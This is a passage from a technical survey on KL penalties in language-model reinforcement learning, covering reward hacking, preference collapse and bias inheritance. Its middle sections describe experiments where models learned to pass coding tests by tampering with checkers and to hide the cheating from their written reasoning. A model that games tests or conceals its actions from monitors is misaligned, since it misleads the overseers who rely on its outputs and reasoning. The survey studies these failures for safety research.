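*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the imitator as a reference and uses uncertainty differently. Its agent maximizes expected reward. The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects more of the same as long as the situation is familiar. When something simple happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that rewards of −L will follow, so its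 estimate of future reward drops. If the estimate falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover.

In the 2024 theorem, an open-minded imitator meant that bad conduct after a new event incurred only a small KL penalty. Here, open-mindedness about rewards makes the agent hand control to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimization never brings about a given simple event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the L required. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every time step.

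The method shares the main drawbacks of the pessimistic imitator. It is not computable, and it treats good and bad novelties alike, so the agent can't achieve anything its mentors never could. The agent might also build a successor that lacks the safeguard and that a mentor couldn't stop.

Some related work looks for guarantees under narrower assumptions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that an agent that can ask a mentor, and can apply what it learns to similar situations, needs help less and less often, even where some mistakes are permanent. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) points out that capable mentors can be expensive or impractical at scale, and studies an agent that can decline to act instead. It shows that this works only if some situations resemble what the agent already knows. If every situation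 is far from what it knows, the agent has no safe way to find out which actions are worthwhile.

Developers can already apply pessimism to the reward instead of the reference. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning a reward model so that it is less likely to overrate outputs. Policies trained on this reward were preferred to human-written responses 36.0% of the time with a KL penalty and 40.8% without one. The unpenalized policy did better even though its KL divergence from the reference was 114, compared with 11.6 for the penalized one. The silent teacher, by contrast, did worse than its reference at a divergence of no more than 20 nats.

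## Programming tasks whose tests can be cheated: fluent text and bad plans

A program can pass its tests without solving the problem, for instance by interfering with the code that checks it. This kind of cheat earns as much reward as an honest solution, whereas the silent teacher's empty replies earned half marks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) planted three flaws that allow such cheating in a set of competition programming problems, to see what models would learn from them. They used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

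In the system prompt, the team described the flaws in plain English and asked the model not to exploit them. They also asked for written reasoning that matched what the model went on to do. They kept only problems that the model solved honestly less than 2% of the time, so cheating was nearly the only way to get more reward. The model got 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for formatting its reasoning correctly. The team trained the model with DAPO, which normally has no KL penalty, and added one toward the reference model.

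Four models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters were trained with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four learned to cheat for most of these values. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, also trained with β at 0.1, learned to cheat faster and more consistently at lower values. Two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in β had similar rates of cheating, but their reasoning differed. With β at 0.02, the model was much more likely to write out an earnest attempt at the problem and then submit a cheat.

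### Cheating that the reasoning leaves out

The same team examined this difference in UK AISI's *Preliminary investigation* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong. They call reasoning unfaithful when it does not match the output, as when a model cheats without mentioning it. Another language model judged each case. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model both without a penalty and with β at 0.02, using three random seeds for each. The reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. In a single pair of runs with Qwen-2.5-32B, unfaithful reasoning rose from about 70% without the penalty to about 100% with it.

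The investigation reports that the penalty increased cheating that a person reading the model's reasoning would miss. It does not report that the penalty increased cheating overall. The result is preliminary because it comes from three seeds on one model and one on another.

The team currently hypothesizes that the penalty suppresses reasoning that describes the cheat. The penalty covers every token, including the reasoning, and a reference model that has just been asked not to cheat will seldom write about cheating. If the model can cheat without working out how in writing, the content of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward, and the penalty pulls the reasoning back towards ordinary problem-solving. The team expects the opposite if the model does need to work out the cheat in writing, because the reward would then favor reasoning that describes it.

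Made-up numbers can illustrate how a small penalty could do this. Suppose the reference plans a cheat in its reasoning once in 10,000 attempts and then carries it out half the time, and that it cheats after ordinary reasoning once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always plans a cheat and carries it out has a KL divergence of 9.9 nats, and one that always cheats after ordinary reasoning has 6.9. At β = 0.02, the 3-nat difference comes to 0.06 points, which is trivial next to the 4 points for passing. But both policies get those 4 points, so the penalty can still determine which one scores higher.

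UK AISI tested the hypothesis by applying the penalty to the code but not the reasoning. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning, which supports the hypothesis but suggests that it is incomplete. In the example above, a penalty on the code alone would favor the planned cheat, because the reference is far more likely to write cheating code after a plan to cheat (a penalty of 0.7 nats against 6.9). Something else must have caused the unfaithful reasoning that remained. Habit is a plausible cause, since the Qwen model's reasoning was mostly unfaithful even without a penalty.

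Deducting half a point whenever the judge found the reasoning unfaithful made the reasoning almost entirely faithful, but the models kept cheating. The team is unsure whether this remedy is safe, since a model might learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more open.

Models that cheated openly went on to misbehave about three times as often in tests unrelated to the programming tasks, which might suggest that the penalty did some good. But the earlier study didn't find this pattern in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, whose average misbehavior score was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with β at 0.02. Golechha and colleagues also warn that misbehavior may be harder to detect in a model that doesn't reason openly about its goals.

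It is hard to say how often this happens outside the laboratory, because the three cheats worked on every problem and were easy to memorize, and the team does not know whether the leading developers use a KL penalty in this kind of training. But many cheats may not need written reasoning. When the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older GPT-4o-mini tasks with known exploits, they could almost always find the exploit without reasoning in writing. The team recommends that any company claiming not to train on its models' reasoning also disclose indirect pressures such as a KL penalty.

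### The price of a cheat

A model can cheat a test with ordinary code and explain it in good English. A common argument against relying on the KL penalty is therefore that it constrains sentences rather than plans. It stops a model from writing gibberish, but a fluent paragraph can lead as naturally to a bad plan as to a good one.

Taken literally, the argument is slightly wrong, because the KL divergence of a whole output covers every choice in it, including the choice to cheat. But the penalty for that choice depends only on how rare it is under the reference, and continuing a cheat probably adds little to the penalty, as with the teacher's silence.

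If the reference uses a cheat once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always uses it diverges from the reference by 6.9 nats, as with GPT-2's explicit text. The table compares the resulting penalty, for this cheat and for rarer ones, with the reward of 1 for passing the tests.

| How often the reference cheats | KL divergence in nats | Penalty at β = 0.04 | Penalty at β = 0.02 | Penalty at β = 0.001 |
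|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a thousand attempts | 6.9 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Once in a million | 13.8 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Once in a billion | 20.7 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.021 |
| Once in a trillion | 27.6 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 0.028 |

At β = 0.04, a policy that always uses the first cheat gets a reward of 0.72 after the penalty, compared with 0.02 for a policy that stays at the reference and solves 2% of the problems honestly. Of the twelve penalties in the table, only the one for a one-in-a-trillion cheat at β = 0.04 exceeds the reward for passing.

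The arithmetic is rough for real training runs, partly because DAPO normally rescales rewards within each group of attempts at a problem. But the penalty was small in UK AISI's runs too, at only about 2–3% of the total loss. The prompt probably also lowered the penalty for cheating, because the reference model is given the same prompt as the policy and is more likely to use the flaws when they are described.

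A larger β would make the cheat less frequent, but it would also limit the gain in correct answers. By the formula for the optimal policy, if the model can't otherwise solve a problem, holding the one-in-a-thousand cheat to 1% of attempts takes a β of about 0.43. At that β, a correct answer that starts at 5% of attempts on another problem rises only to about 35%.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the argument about sentences and plans a more formal basis by distinguishing between penalizing changes in a policy's actions and penalizing changes in the situations it reaches. Suppose an agent tampers with a test in the first of 100 steps and then works normally. If the tampering adds 6.9 nats, the average is only 0.07 nats per step, so the policy appears to have hardly changed. But the agent spends nearly all its time in a situation that the reference would reach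 once in a thousand attempts, and a penalty on situations would reflect that.

They also recommend replacing the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. For a policy that always uses a one-in-a-thousand cheat, the χ² divergence is 999. For one that raises correct answers from 5% to 90%, it is about 15. The penalty for the cheat is therefore about 66 times the penalty for the honest improvement, compared with about three times under the KL divergence (6.9 nats against 2.4). But the χ² divergence also penalizes rarity, so an honest solution that starts at one in a thousand would receive the same penalty as the cheat.

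Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. Penalizing changes in situations gave a higher true reward in every environment. In some, the usual penalty on actions was hard to tune to prevent reward hacking while still allowing much improvement.

### What a model is unlikely to try

There is also a good argument for the penalty. A game-playing program that starts from random moves has no normal strategy to stay close to, so it will exploit any bug that scores points. A pretrained language model starts from what people write, and people seldom propose bizarre strategies. If training moves it only a little, it will mostly do ordinary things somewhat better, and the designer needn't foresee and forbid every strange alternative. The penalty did help in this way against the odd formatting that fooled the AI judge in Ackermann and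 colleagues' mathematics runs.

The argument is probably right about bizarre strategies, but at a low β their absence may be due more to the starting point than to the penalty. Reinforcement learning can reward only outputs that the model produces. If a run samples a million outputs and the model's output probabilities don't change, a one-in-a-billion cheat has about a 0.1% chance of appearing at all. The penalty would not have deterred that cheat at any β in the table.

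Two experiments suggest that whether a model learns to cheat depends a good deal on the starting model. Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the cheats, then ran reinforcement learning with no hints in the prompt and no KL penalty. The two Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, the researchers also found it harder than expected to elicit cheating through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another.

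This protection is weaker against cheats that are merely uncommon. A one-in-a-thousand cheat would turn up about a thousand times in a million samples, and training would reinforce it each time. A strategy that was too rare to sample at the start can also become likely during training, once the model has learned part of it.

### Other experiments that vary β

A weak penalty also slowed a failure without preventing it in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). The reward was the model's own certainty about its answers, which a model can raise without writing better programs. With β at 0.005, certainty grew more slowly and performance collapsed less severely than with no penalty, but the model still got worse.

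Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied a case small enough to calculate exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits, using a checker that accepted certain wrong answers as well as the right one. At the optimum, answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, so the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones should match the reference's at every β.

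Without a penalty, the result depended on how many problems each wrong answer passed. When the checker accepted a given wrong answer on only one of the 64 problems, training lowered the share of accepted answers that were wrong from roughly 13% by about 10 percentage points. The same parameters handle every problem, so each rejection on one problem made the answer less likely on all of them. When one wrong answer passed on every problem, there were no rejections to make it less likely, and at a higher learning rate its share rose by 60 percentage points.

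A KL penalty pulls both results back towards the reference. In the first case, raising β to 0.3 removed the whole reduction in wrong answers and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that "KL is not a free defense", since it helps only if the reference's mixture of right and wrong answers is better than the one training would reach. The cheats in UK AISI's experiments worked on every problem, so they resemble the second case, where staying close to the reference's mixture helps. However, Li and colleagues used a very small model, and its wrong answers were single two-digit numbers, which are much simpler than a strategy for cheating.

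Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no choice of β guarantees a solution. Suppose a checker accepts two kinds of program, A and B. In one possible world A is correct and B is a cheat, and in another the reverse is true. The rewards, samples and gradients are identical in both worlds, so any rule that relies on them alone and makes B rarer will reduce cheating in one world and correct answers in the other. A KL penalty is such a rule because it uses only the policy, the reference and the checker's rewards.

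This is a worst-case result, and a penalty can still help when the reference prefers honest solutions. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, describe the practical difficulty as suppressing hacking while still permitting legitimate improvement. Their alternative needs no trusted reference policy, but it needs early experience free of hacking. The agent learns from this experience to estimate how good a course of action is. When a reward is surprising, the agent predicts how it would behave with and without learning from that experience. It discards the experience if learning from it would lead to behavior that the agent currently rates as worse. In four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

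Moya and colleagues instead audit some of the accepted answers to find out which are really correct. Their correction uses the audits to make cheats less likely and correct answers more likely, and it works if it outweighs the pressure from the checker's reward. In their language-model experiment, ordinary training raised the checker's reward while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the fall.

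## Biases that survive even an accurate reward

A KL penalty can distort training even when the reward contains no errors. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even if a reward model represents people's preferences exactly, the trained policy misrepresents them, because the optimal policy depends on the reference policy's probabilities as well as on the reward.

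Suppose someone asks a chatbot to suggest a drink, and 70% of people prefer the answer "coffee" to "tea". Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards of the two answers differ by log(7/3). At β = 1, training multiplies the reference's odds of coffee by 7/3. If the reference suggests both drinks equally often, the trained policy suggests coffee 70% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. If the reference suggests coffee 90% of the time, the odds rise from 9 to 21, and the trained policy suggests it about 95% of the time. If the reference suggests coffee only 10% of the time, the trained policy suggests it about 21% of the time, so the drink most people prefer is still the less likely suggestion.

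Write p_ref for the reference's probability of coffee and p_people for the share of people who prefer it. At β = 1, the trained policy's probability of coffee is

p_ref p_people / [ p_ref p_people + (1 − p_ref)(1 − p_people) ].

The reference and the population's preferences enter the formula in the same way, so they affect the result equally. A reference at 70% and a population at 90% would also give 95%.

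### What a lower β does

Lowering β gives people's preferences more weight, but it also exaggerates them, because training multiplies the reference's odds by (7/3)^(1/β). The table shows how often the trained policy suggests coffee.

| Reference's probability of coffee | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99.998% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 21% | 38% | 99.8% |

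At β = 0.1 the reference hardly matters, but the policy almost never suggests tea, which 30% of people prefer. For the reference that starts at 10%, a β of about 0.28 would give 70%, but that value is specific to this question and this reference. For the reference that starts at 90%, no β works, because the preferred answer's probability is already too high and training can only raise it.

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which the policy practically ignores a minority's preference. A small β or a lopsided reference can cause it. If the reference gives tea a probability of one in a million and 70% of people prefer tea, the policy trained at β = 1 gives it a probability of about two in a million.

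Lopsided reference models seem to be common. Xiao and colleagues took pairs of replies to the same prompt from a dataset and compared their probabilities under two reference models, based on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One reply was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect length is the cause, since the probability of a reply shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a reply that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely.

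This explanation also weakens the evidence for collapse. The probability that a policy recommends coffee is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that recommend it, short or long. A policy can therefore strongly favor one wording over another without ignoring anybody's opinion.

Other penalties have the same problem. The f-divergences, which include both directions of the KL divergence and the χ² divergence, average some function of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. With any of them, the optimal policy is still the reference multiplied by a factor that rises with the reward. At β = 1, references that give coffee 90% and 10% lead to policies that give it 94% and 14% under the χ² divergence, and 94% and 27% under the forward KL. Xiao and colleagues add that divergences other than the reverse KL distort preferences even when the reference is uniform. The χ² divergence,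 for example, would give coffee 61% instead of 70%, because only the reverse KL has the exponential factor that the Bradley-Terry model requires.

### Matching preferences with entropy

Xiao and colleagues then ask what term would make a policy match people's preferences, so that each output's probability is proportional to exp( r(y) ). Suppose the objective adds a term R(π(y)) to the reward of each output. At the optimum,

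r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant

for every output. A policy matches people's preferences if r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant, and substituting this gives

R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π R(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy maximizes the objective. The average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy, so a policy that maximizes reward plus entropy matches the preferences. This is equivalent to maximizing reward with a KL penalty at β = 1 toward a reference that gives every possible output the same probability.

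Nearly all possible outputs are nonsense, however, and a uniform reference doesn't discourage them. In the team's experiments, the OPT model trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the average token probability, and lower values generally indicate more natural text. The Llama model wrote more normally, but one of its printed samples is the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times. GPT-2 had also produced gibberish in 2019 when OpenAI gave it only an entropy bonus.

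The practical version therefore brings back the reference policy as a filter. It applies the entropy term to text whose probability under the reference is at least a set threshold, and an ordinary KL penalty to less likely text. The team tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. A hundred-token reply almost never has a probability that high, so the threshold presumably applies to single tokens, although the proof is about whole replies.

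To measure the result, Xiao and colleagues sampled two replies to each test prompt and calculated the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for them and the reward model's preference. The average, which they call the preference-matching divergence, fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

These are improvements on the team's own measure, but 1.57 is still a poor match. A policy would get the same score by always giving the reply that the reward model preferred only 21% of the time. The OPT figures also come from a run with β = 0.1, in which the team divided the rewards by β before calculating the target preferences. This turns a 70% preference into a target of nearly 100%. The team defends the division as a way to calibrate an imperfect reward model, but in using it they give up the original aim of protecting minorities.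 At β = 1, the improvement for OPT was smaller, from 1.17 to 0.89.

The new method also had side effects. In the Llama run that scored 1.57, replies averaged 254 tokens, compared with 108 under standard RLHF. Although the method was derived from an entropy bonus, it produced less varied text as measured by entropy (0.79, compared with 1.05).

### Whether answers should mirror opinion

Xiao and colleagues treat a policy as biased if its answers aren't distributed the same way as people's preferences. They limit this to questions without a single correct answer, because a chatbot shouldn't repeat a misconception as often as people believe it. Their best example is a restaurant chain that asks a model whether customers would prefer a new vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. Splits of 90 to 10 and 20 to 80 should lead to different menus, and a model that always names one dish would mislead the chain.

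But that example calls for a model that can report the spread of opinion. A chatbot could do this in a single reply by saying that most customers would choose the vegan dish and about a tenth would not. Giving one answer to 90% of users and the other to 10% is a poor substitute, because each user sees only one answer and can't tell that others got a different one.

Human comparisons are also an uncertain guide to opinion. A 70% preference for coffee may mean that seven in ten people firmly prefer it, or that every labeler is unsure and chooses it 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish between these cases. Some disagreement is also error. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, researchers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, and a policy that reproduced that disagreement would give many readers the worse summary.

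For advice to individuals, giving the majority's answer every time may be better than matching the spread of preferences, and a low β does roughly that. The reversal at β = 1 is much harder to defend, whatever one thinks of preference matching. When 70% of people prefer coffee and the policy suggests it 21% of the time, the policy neither follows the majority nor reflects the range of opinion.

### Answers with equal rewards

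Lowering β can overcome the reference policy's preference between two outputs only if their rewards differ. If the rewards are equal, the outputs keep the same log-odds as in the reference at every positive β, as the cheats and correct answers did in the earlier examples. The same is true among correct answers when a test checks only correctness, because they all receive the same reward.

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether trained networks follow this identity. It uses sequences generated from hidden Markov processes, so that what a model should believe is known exactly. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens that give clues about the current state. In the main version, the hidden state has a task part and a nuisance part, and there are six tokens in three classes of two. The task part affects which class is likely,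 and the nuisance part affects which token within a class is likely.

In the experiment, small transformers first learned to predict the next token almost perfectly. They were then trained to choose a token at certain points in the sequence, with a reward of 1 if the token's class matched the task part of the hidden state. Each class had two tokens, and both earned the same reward. The pretrained models preferred one or the other depending on the preceding sequence, and the experiment tested whether this preference would survive the reward training.

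To measure it, the team plotted the trained policy's log-odds between the two tokens against the reference's, with one point per sequence. A slope of 1 means training kept the reference's preferences, and a slope of 0 means the policy's choice no longer depends on them. With β at 0.04 or more, the slopes were between 0.93 and 1.02 for GRPO, DPO and training with the exact gradient of the penalized objective.

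Without a penalty, the slope fell to 0.43 under GRPO and to 0.12 with the exact gradient, and the policies settled on one token per class for nearly every sequence. Under GRPO, the outcome changed somewhere between β = 0.003 and β = 0.02. The identity also holds below that range, so a very weak penalty has the right optimum but is probably too weak for training to reach it. Developers have used values on both sides of that range. Li, Zheng and colleagues point out that earlier reasoning recipes set β at 0.04 and 0.001, and that most current ones set it to zero.

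They also trained models by supervised fine-tuning on the choices of a demonstrator who always knew the right class and always named the same token for that class. The resulting policy earned about the same reward (0.69) as one trained with a KL penalty at β = 1. But its choices responded only 15% as strongly to the nuisance part as the pretrained model's had, while the penalized policy's responded as strongly as before. The fine-tuned network still contained nearly all the nuisance information that could help to predict the next token, but it mostly no longer used that information to choose.

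### Qwen models and the missing penalty

The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, which read a long stream made up of six different letters from the same process and then named the next letter. GRPO again rewarded only the class. With β at 0.3 or more, the slope returned to between 1.00 and 1.08 within 1,000 steps. With β at 0.04, it first rose to between 6 and 9. The team continued only one of these runs, and its slope took 4,000 to 10,000 steps to return to about 1.

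Without a penalty, the slope rose to between ten and twenty. A slope of ten turns a mild preference of 60% to 40% into one of more than 98%. In this experiment, removing the penalty made the Qwen language models exaggerate the reference's preferences, whereas the small transformers had dropped them. Li, Zheng and colleagues don't know why.

These results come from artificial streams and single-token decisions. The team notes that nobody has measured the size of the effect in ordinary fine-tuning.

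### Who decides when the reward does not

Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a sentence about a doctor can have two correct English translations. Suppose both translations get the maximum reward, and the reference policy writes "he" in 90% of its correct translations. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy still writes "he" in 90% of them, however accurate the reward is and however low β is. With supervised fine-tuning instead, the policy learns the habits of whoever wrote the example translations. With neither method, the result depends on training details that nobody chose.

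Those details are not entirely random. Li, Zheng and colleagues repeated the unpenalized runs in the main world with eight random seeds for each combination of three pretrained transformers and two training methods. All 48 runs collapsed. In 17 of 18 combinations of model, class and method, all eight seeds settled on the same token, so some feature of the pretrained network had determined the outcome in advance. But the outcome was unrelated to the reference's average preference, since the runs settled on the token it preferred in only five of nine cases.

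A reference policy's choice between two correct answers depends on context and may rest on real evidence, as it did in the hidden Markov experiments. It may also reflect a preference for clear wording that the reward leaves out. People who write example data can choose deliberately, and others can ask them to explain or change their choices, though in practice they may never have thought about the doctor's pronoun. It is harder to find a reason to prefer the accidental outcome.

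The developer can also make the decision directly by changing the reward. This takes more work because somebody has to notice that the reward treats the answers alike and then decide what the policy should do.

### Objectives that call for narrow output

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself causes much of the loss of variety in reinforcement learning, so even perfect optimization would not prevent it. A low β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability, and answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. Either effect can leave nearly all the policy's probability on one kind of answer.

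They demonstrated this with a simple task. Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, in a required format, and either number earned a reward of 1. They trained it with several values of β from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds. All but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model was more likely to produce.

The identity predicts that the policy should keep the original odds between the two numbers, so a complete collapse is more extreme than it predicts. Experiments by Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the training run may have been too short. Their Qwen models also exaggerated the reference's preference at a β of 0.04 and needed thousands of steps to return to the original odds, while GX-Chen and colleagues trained for only about 500.

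The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward to cancel the reference's preference among good answers. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Let z be the good answer that the reference considers most likely. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

r(z) + β [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ].

A good answer gets a larger bonus the rarer it is under the reference. With these bonuses, the optimal policy gives every good answer the same probability. In the translation example, with β at 0.1, the version with "she" would get a bonus of 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22, and the optimal policy would use the two pronouns equally often.

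With MARA, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still used the right format. The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B for open-ended chat and counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave to the same question. The average was 4.0 before training and slightly lower after GRPO. With MARA it was 4.1 using a reverse KL penalty and 4.6 using a forward one, although another measure of variety, based on the meaning of the answers, did not improve. MARA also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model not used in training. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method.

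The method has a drawback that the simple tasks don't reveal. It removes the reference policy's preferences among all answers above the threshold, including any preference for coherent text that the reward fails to measure. It is therefore safest when the reward covers everything that matters, as in the number task. An even split is also a choice about how the policy should behave, and in some contexts it would be the wrong choice.

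*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and describes the KL penalty as only counteracting the resulting pressure toward a single outcome. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that rare successes count for more. A KL penalty would then no longer be needed to prevent collapse, but it would still pull the policy toward the outcomes the reference policy favors.

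### Political leanings before and after tuning

There is little evidence that a KL penalty passes on a particular social or political bias. Several studies compare models before and after tuning, but their findings differ on where the bias comes from, and they rarely separate the penalty's effect from that of other parts of training.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tracked political positions across the training stages of OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public. They asked each version to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, in many different wordings. Positions on eight policy issues leaned the same way after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and generally became stronger after pretraining. For instance, the models tended to favor expanded welfare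 and environmental protection and to oppose restrictive migration policy.

The tuned model may have kept the positions of its reference, learned them again from the later training data, or both, because that data had the same slant. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in the two OLMo pretraining datasets, by 6.3 to 1 in the fine-tuning data and by 4.5 to 1 in the DPO data. Ceron and colleagues say that their results are correlations, and OLMo 3 is the only model for which they had every training stage.

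Other studies find little political bias in pretrained models for tuned models to inherit. According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), the pretrained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer survey questions near the political center, while their tuned versions answer much like strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) likewise reports that pretrained models are close to neutral and that instruction tuning shifts all three tested open model families to the left. If these findings are right, a penalty toward the pretrained model would reduce the bias.

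The apparent neutrality may be partly an artifact, though. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that pretrained models often write incoherent text or fail to follow the question, and these noisy answers average out near the center. Studies that look inside a model can partly avoid this problem. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concludes that tuning makes the model neutral on the surface but leaves its internal partisan structure intact. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), a study of opinions on US Supreme Court cases, finds no significant correlation between models' leanings and their post-training data.

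Reinforcement learning usually uses the supervised fine-tuned model as its reference, so the reference can carry biases that first appeared in fine-tuning. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's suggestion, may be an example. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a misleading cue in the prompt changed an answer that the model otherwise got right. The rate rose from 5.3% in a pretrained model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. A penalty toward the pretrained model would discourage this behavior, but a penalty toward the fine-tuned model would help preserve it.

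### A closer test with gender identity

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test because it compares two references for the same pretrained models. It studies Llama and Pythia models trained with DPO at β = 0.1, with either the pretrained model or the supervised fine-tuned one as the reference. The models continued sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier flagged continuations that portrayed the person negatively. The table gives the percentage of negative continuations for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse identities minus the percentage for binary ones.

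| Model | Pretrained | Supervised | DPO, pretrained reference | DPO, supervised reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

In every row, the gap after DPO was larger with the supervised reference. For three of the models, that reference also had the larger gap before DPO, as expected if DPO passes on the reference's bias. But the two references for the smallest Pythia model were about equally biased and still led to different results, and the gap for Llama 13B more than doubled even with the less biased reference. The preference data may have added bias, since it included heated online debates about transgender people. The classifier may also count a sympathetic story about discrimination as negative, and many of the continuations that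 became more negative were about hardship or rejection.

Ovalle and colleagues then tested more directly whether the trained model inherits the reference's bias, using 15,600 pairs of stigmatizing sentences that differed only in the group they described. Across these pairs, they correlated the reference's preference with DPO's implicit reward, the log-ratio between the trained policy's probability and the reference's. They read positive correlations as a sign that the model preserved the reference's bias and correlations near zero as a sign that it did not. The results were weak and mixed, from 0.21 for Llama 13B with a pretrained reference to −0.37 for Pythia 2.8B with a supervised one.

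The mathematics of the penalty suggests a different reading, because the implicit reward measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference. The policy's final preference is the reference's preference plus that change, so if the change is unrelated to the original bias, the bias remains in full. Simple inheritance should therefore produce a correlation near zero, while a positive correlation suggests that training amplified the bias and a negative one suggests that it reduced the bias. On this reading, training slightly amplified the reference's bias in the Llama models and partly corrected it in most of the Pythia models.

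Even a clear pattern would not have isolated the effect of the anchor. DPO normally starts from the same model that it uses as the reference, and a model can keep a bias just because training never pushed against it. To separate these two explanations, researchers would have to keep the starting model and rewards fixed and vary only β or the reference. Li, Zheng and colleagues varied β in this way for letters in an artificial stream, but none of these studies did so for a social or political bias.

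## Mathematical reasoning: what is gained and lost by dropping the penalty

The main reason for a KL penalty is that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. In mathematics, a rule can instead compare the final answer with the known one, and it stays equally accurate throughout training, so this reason no longer applies. Lambert likewise attributes the penalty's shrinking role to verifiable rewards being much less prone to overoptimization.

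Other reasons for a penalty remain, because the rule checks only the answer. A wrong argument that reaches the right number gets full reward, and forgetting unrelated skills doesn't lower the reward. Without a penalty, all policies that always answer correctly are equally optimal, whether they use one method or ten and whether or not they keep their other skills. Dymetman points out that the objective then makes no reference to the starting model, which makes forgetting possible.

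### How GRPO applies the penalty

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its DeepSeekMath project with a KL term in the objective. According to *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the reference in that setup was a model such as the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, those two score 1.73 and the other six score −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and only the KL term affects the policy.

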